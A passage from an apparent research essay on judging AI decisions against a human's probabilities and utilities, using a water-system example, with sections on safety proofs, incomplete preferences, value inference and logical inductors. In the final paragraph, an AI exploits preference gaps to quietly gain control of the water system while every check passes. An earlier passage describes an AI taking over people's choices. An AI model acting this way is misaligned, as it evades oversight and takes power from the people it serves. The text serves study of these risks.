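This total is just below the 0.003 that the human could accept when the possible loss is 1,000. About 95 per cent of it comes from doubt about the model, so even a proof that poisoning was impossible in the model would reduce it only to 0.002. If the human gave the model a 0.05 chance of leaving out something important, the total would be about 0.005, and they should refuse the plan.

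One response is that the model doesn't have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, how detailed it must be depends on the specification and on where people will use the AI. Where feasible, the model's designers should err on the side of caution. For example, the model could allow any ground movement of up to five centimetres instead of predicting how the ground will move, and a proof would then hold for every movement in that range. However, the verifier will reject some good plans because of movements that would never have happened. A cautious range for ground movement also doesn't protect against a chemical that the designers left out of the model.

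Another response is to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AIs refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites research on learning such models with a measurable error. But a small error on past records is weak evidence that the model will be accurate about a filter that will produce water unlike any in those records. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats guaranteed safety as a research priority but acknowledges that sound models of the physical world "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests translating parts of what an AI has learned into verified code, but its example shows that this has limits, since a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one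 they use to recognise their own mother. In the water plan, the flow through the pipes could similarly be written as code, but the soil pattern that engineers have no word for may not be.

Even with a perfect model, a proof of safety wouldn't show that the AI's decision was right by P_H and U_H. Several plans might satisfy the specification, including some worse than leaving the old system alone. To prove that building is the best action, the specification would have to include the whole expected-utility comparison, and the model would have to include P_H or probabilities that the human trusts as much. A proof of safety does limit how badly things can go, which may be what the human most wants when the possible loss is 1,000 and the possible gain is 10.

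Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with formal proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims based on uncertain evidence. In the water plan, Lean could check that the settings are safe according to the model, and two AIs could debate whether the model is good enough. If the opposing AI knew of a chemical that the model left out, it could name the chemical, and the human could have the water tested. But the claim that the model leaves out nothing dangerous is unstable, since a single omission makes it false. If neither AI knows about the chemical, the debate won't reveal it.

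## Humans without coherent probabilities and utilities

The methods described so far mostly compare an AI's decisions with one probability function, P_H, and one utility function, U_H. Real people don't have such a pair. If this is just a human failing, an AI might correct it for them. But if it is reasonable, the correction would replace their values with someone else's.

### What arguments about exploitation establish

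The case for coherence is strongest for someone who wants to maximize one thing. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives for less money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never state one.

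But someone planning a water system may care about both an ancient wood and how soon people get clean water, and have no rate of exchange between them. To represent such a person's preferences with a utility function, we need the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
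- **Transitivity:** if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if they prefer X to Y, they prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

AI safety researchers often say that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book argument is, but it restricts probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that no other policy beats, but it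 assumes completeness and transitivity. Separate arguments that people who break a particular condition can lose money rely on further assumptions.

Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that there isn't even an argument of this kind for continuity. Suppose the human would refuse any plan that added any risk of poisoning the water, however small. No finite utility for poisoning, such as the −1,000 used earlier, can represent this preference. The human would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and would also pay a penny to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. The human gets a lower risk for each penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem extreme.

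### When an AI is neither right nor wrong

Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). A person who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it.

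Suppose the AI has to choose a route for the main pipe. One route spares an ancient wood, while the other cuts through it but brings clean water to 400 homes one year sooner. The human prefers neither route to the other, and making the first slightly cheaper doesn't change this. We can represent the human by two utility functions, each weighing the wood against the homes in a way the human finds acceptable. The human prefers one option to another only if it has higher utility under both functions.

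| Route | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Spares the wood | 6 | 4 |
| Spares the wood, at slightly lower cost | 7 | 5 |
| Connects the homes sooner | 4 | 6 |

If the AI chooses the first route when the cheaper version is available, it is wrong, because both functions rank the cheaper version higher. If it has to choose between the cheaper version and the faster route, neither choice is right or wrong by the human's preferences. To apply Demski's formula to that choice, someone would have to combine U₁ and U₂ into a single U_H, and the human's preferences don't determine how much weight each gets. The cheaper woodland route scores higher if U₁ gets more than a quarter of the weight, and otherwise the faster route scores at least as high.

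An AI can still make a mistake through a series of choices that are each acceptable. Suppose it starts with the cheaper woodland route, switches to the faster route, and then switches to the original, more expensive woodland route. The human objects to neither switch but ends up with a plan worse than the first by both functions. This is the standard argument that incomplete preferences make people exploitable.

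Thornley replies that you can prevent the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. He argues that this policy never requires you to act against your preferences, provided that they are transitive, you know which choices are coming and you can plan ahead. Anyone who approves the AI's decisions one at a time therefore also needs a record of the options it has turned down.

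Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that people with incomplete preferences still have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can't swap one for the other directly, they can get stuck with mushroom, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes waive a veto, with probabilities that leave their chance of anchovy unchanged. If this makes pepperoni 10 percentage points more likely and mushroom 10 points less likely, both expect to gain.

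Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive, not rigorous. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers and veto any swap that either dislikes, without planning ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a different rule avoids the problem. The agent compares whole plans and rules out any that are worse than another. If several remain, it avoids those that were worse than an alternative it had earlier. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and its preferences can stay incomplete however many choices it faces.

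Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict what an AI will do. But someone who wants an AI to serve a person needs to know what that person prefers, and a person can pick one of two routes without preferring it. It seems reasonable for people to have gaps in their preferences, so an AI shouldn't treat a gap as an error to correct. But the pizza example suggests that a person might authorise an AI to fill some gaps for them.

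### Preferences formed in the act of choosing

A gap in a person's preferences may close when they have to decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that sometimes they do not put different values on one scale. If so, there may be no fact about which route the human prefers until they have thought about it. The paper concludes that learning a single reward function is unsuitable outside narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

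*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Better forecasts of the results wouldn't necessarily have made the choice easier. Most philosophers who work on such cases think the difficulty lies in the values themselves, but a minority think the student simply didn't know which option was better. If the minority is right, such choices have a correct answer even when the human doesn't know it, so the AI's choice of route is right or wrong. But if the human can't find that answer by thinking, they can't use it to check the AI.

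Wang argues that AIs built as optimisers can't recognise such choices. An AI that adds up weighted scores will always find a winner or a tie. An AI can instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but that list is too long. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and nobody finds it hard to choose between those. The two functions in the route example avoid this problem because each is a complete weighing of everything the human cares about, and no acceptable weighing would favour the cake. But someone has to find out which weighings the human accepts.

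The usual way of collecting preferences makes this harder, because people who are asked to pick the better of two outputs often aren't allowed to say they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the AI, because they may choose differently each time. An AI that considers a person irrational, and is too sure of what they want, has less reason to leave decisions to them, so it may take over the choices they most need to make themselves.

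### Inferring values from someone who makes mistakes

People also have inconsistencies that they would want an AI to correct. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that an AI can't learn how to do this from their behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

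Suppose a manager can either patch or replace a worn pipe each year, and always patches. Here are three explanations:

| How the manager chooses | Value of patching | Value of replacing | What an AI serving these values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action | 1 | 0 | Patch |
| Patches out of habit, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes the worse action | −1 | 0 | Replace |

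All three predict the same behaviour. Watching the manager for longer doesn't help, because the theorem applies even if the AI already knows what the manager would do in every situation. If values can range from −1 to 1, the wrong action could lose up to 2, and the AI can't tell which action is wrong. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that no policy can guarantee less than half the greatest possible loss.

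The ambiguity is more serious than the one from Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The explanations in the table lead to opposite recommendations, so nobody can apply Demski's criterion without first choosing between them.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's rewards and the planner, which turns those rewards into actions. Reversing both the rewards and the planner's response to them leaves the predicted actions unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite.

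They also argue that the explanation people would accept is probably more complicated than the bad ones in the table, which need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The acceptable explanation has to specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. A person's real values and habits presumably produce their behaviour, so a description of those values and habits might also be the shortest way to generate it. But this wouldn't solve the problem of the minus signs.

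In a common model of human error, people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose the manager patches the pipe 88 per cent of the time. This fits β = 1 if patching is better by 2, β = 2 if it is better by 1, and β = −1 if it is worse by 2. We can conclude that patching is better if we make the modest assumption that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. To find out how much better, we also have to know β.

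Assumptions like this can work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that watching people in several environments can also narrow down their rewards, if we assume that they are fully rational.

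The assumptions become harder to choose when errors are systematic. Suppose someone divides the value of a benefit by one plus the number of years they have to wait. They prefer 100 now to 150 next year, because the 150 is worth only 75 to them now. But they prefer 150 in six years to 100 in five, and will change their mind when the five years are up. This resembles hyperbolic discounting, which many researchers think fits people better than a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if someone doesn't discount at a constant rate, their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

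Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions normative because they include judgments about what counts as a mistake. Most people would agree that it is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, and that it isn't a mistake to pay more because the chocolate tastes better. People usually agree about such cases, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. But any proof that an AI's decision is right by the resulting P_H and U_H depends on these judgments about mistakes, and the human should know who made them.

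### Beliefs under limited computation

If nobody can recover a coherent P_H, we could use a less demanding standard that allows for limited computation. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the probability is the share's price. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the criterion it has to meet: no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from its prices. This is less demanding than coherence, which rules out losing to any Dutch book, because a logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to traders that can find its mistakes fairly quickly.

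The criterion guarantees that the price of every statement converges. Suppose the price of "these 3,000 valve settings are safe" kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60 forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below $0.40 and sell it above $0.60. It would make at least $0.20 per cycle and never risk more than a small amount, and its total profit would grow without limit.

But the criterion sets no deadline for prices to settle, so it offers no protection for a single decision. A trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of mistakes, so an inductor could price the valve statement at $0.99 for a million days, even if the settings would burst the mains, and still meet the criterion.

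Logical inductors can make sense of Demski's example about the digit of pi, because an inductor can assign a probability of 0.5 to the digit being odd until it has had time to calculate it. But since an inductor's probabilities change as it calculates, whether a decision is "right by P_H" depends on which day's probabilities are used. The valve settings might be wrong by the probabilities of day 10 and right by those of day 10,000, and the theory doesn't determine which day to use.

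In principle, anyone with enough computing power could check a decision against an inductor by running the inductor up to an agreed day. The result would also depend on the inductor's starting weights. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains that an inductor assigns weights to many prediction algorithms and increases the weights of those that do well. Inductors with different starting weights can disagree for a long time, and the criterion doesn't determine which is closest to a particular person. The human would have to rely on whoever chose the starting weights and on the computer that ran the calculation.

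### The judgment a person would reach on reflection

Another substitute is the judgment the human would reach with more time to think. Demski meant something like this when he said the right prior was one people would endorse on reflection. The best-known version for humanity as a whole is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described in 2004 as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", among other improvements. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) quotes this passage and questions the assumption that an idealised state reflects people's values more truly than their present one.

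Reflection may not lead to a single answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. They also describe an experiment in which people judged what was rational in a choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. If the human would choose the woodland route after talking to ecologists first and the faster route after talking to residents first, "what they would choose on reflection" still does not determine which route to take.

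*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a version that someone could observe. The test is whether, at a chosen later time, the human would prefer a readily available alternative to the course of events being judged. The verdict depends on the time chosen, because the human might regret losing the wood when judging after one year but be glad of the pipe after ten. The AI may also have influenced those later preferences, so the human's satisfaction doesn't prove that the decision was good.

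Only the human can give this verdict, and only after reflecting. Until then, they have to trust the AI's prediction of it. They could test such predictions by choosing a few smaller decisions at random, spending a month thinking about each, and comparing their conclusions with the AI's sealed predictions. This would work best if the AI took no part in the month's discussions. The test wouldn't show whether the AI could predict the result of several years' thought, or of thinking with concepts the human doesn't yet have.

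*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that no one can apply extrapolated volition until the whole problem of extrapolation is solved. It suggests enforcing a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which people can partly check today. Engineers wouldn't need to know what anyone would want on reflection to check whether the AI had reported the sensor readings accurately. That check would expose some bad advice, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two routes.

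### Ranges of probabilities

A person who can't honestly give the water plan a 0.4 chance of working might still say that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.5. We can then replace P_H with a set of probability functions and update each one on the evidence. Under a rule associated with the economist Truman Bewley, the human prefers building to doing nothing only if building has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. With the original utilities, the results depend on the sensor record:

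| Strength of the record | Chance of success | Expected utility of building | Building is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times likelier if the plan will work | 0.79 to 0.90 | +5.9 to +8.0 | right |
| 1.2 times likelier if the plan will work | 0.34 to 0.55 | −3.2 to +0.9 | neither right nor wrong |
| Twice as likely if the plan will fail | 0.18 to 0.33 | −6.5 to −3.3 | wrong |

This is much easier to check than the other substitutes. The checker only has to look at the two ends of the range, because everything in between gives an intermediate result. To show that building is right, the record has to favour the plan by a factor of more than 7/3 (about 2.33), compared with 1.5 for a single prior of 0.4. A debate or an audit could test this as before. The human states the range, which they can do without reading the record, but they and the AI still need to agree on what the record means.

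If the range is too wide, hardly any decision counts as right or wrong. Someone who puts the initial chance of success anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99 needs a record that favours the plan by a factor of more than 99 before the plan counts as right. Doubts about the AI can have the same effect. If a misaligned AI could cause a loss of 1,000, and the human puts the chance of misalignment between 0.001 and 0.01, delegating the water plan is worth between +2 and −7.

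A more permissive rule allows any action that is best under at least one function. It can always rank two actions, but its rankings may be intransitive. In the route example, it ranks the original woodland route at least as high as the faster route, by U₁, and the faster route at least as high as the cheaper woodland route, by U₂. But it ranks the original woodland route below the cheaper one. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) notes that these two kinds of preference each satisfy at least one of completeness and transitivity, while a more general kind can violate both.

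Ranges can also apply to values. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a theorem that a set of pairs can represent a broad class of rational agents with incomplete preferences. Each pair contains a probability function and a desirability function. An AI's decision would then be wrong if some available alternative were better under every pair.

The remaining gaps give the AI some freedom, which it could use for its own purposes. Suppose it makes 100 decisions that the human's preferences leave open, and each time chooses the option that gives it more control over the water system. Checking each choice against the human's preferences would reveal nothing wrong. The human can prevent this by deciding beforehand what the AI must do when the functions disagree, such as leaving things as they are, asking the human, or letting someone else toss a coin.
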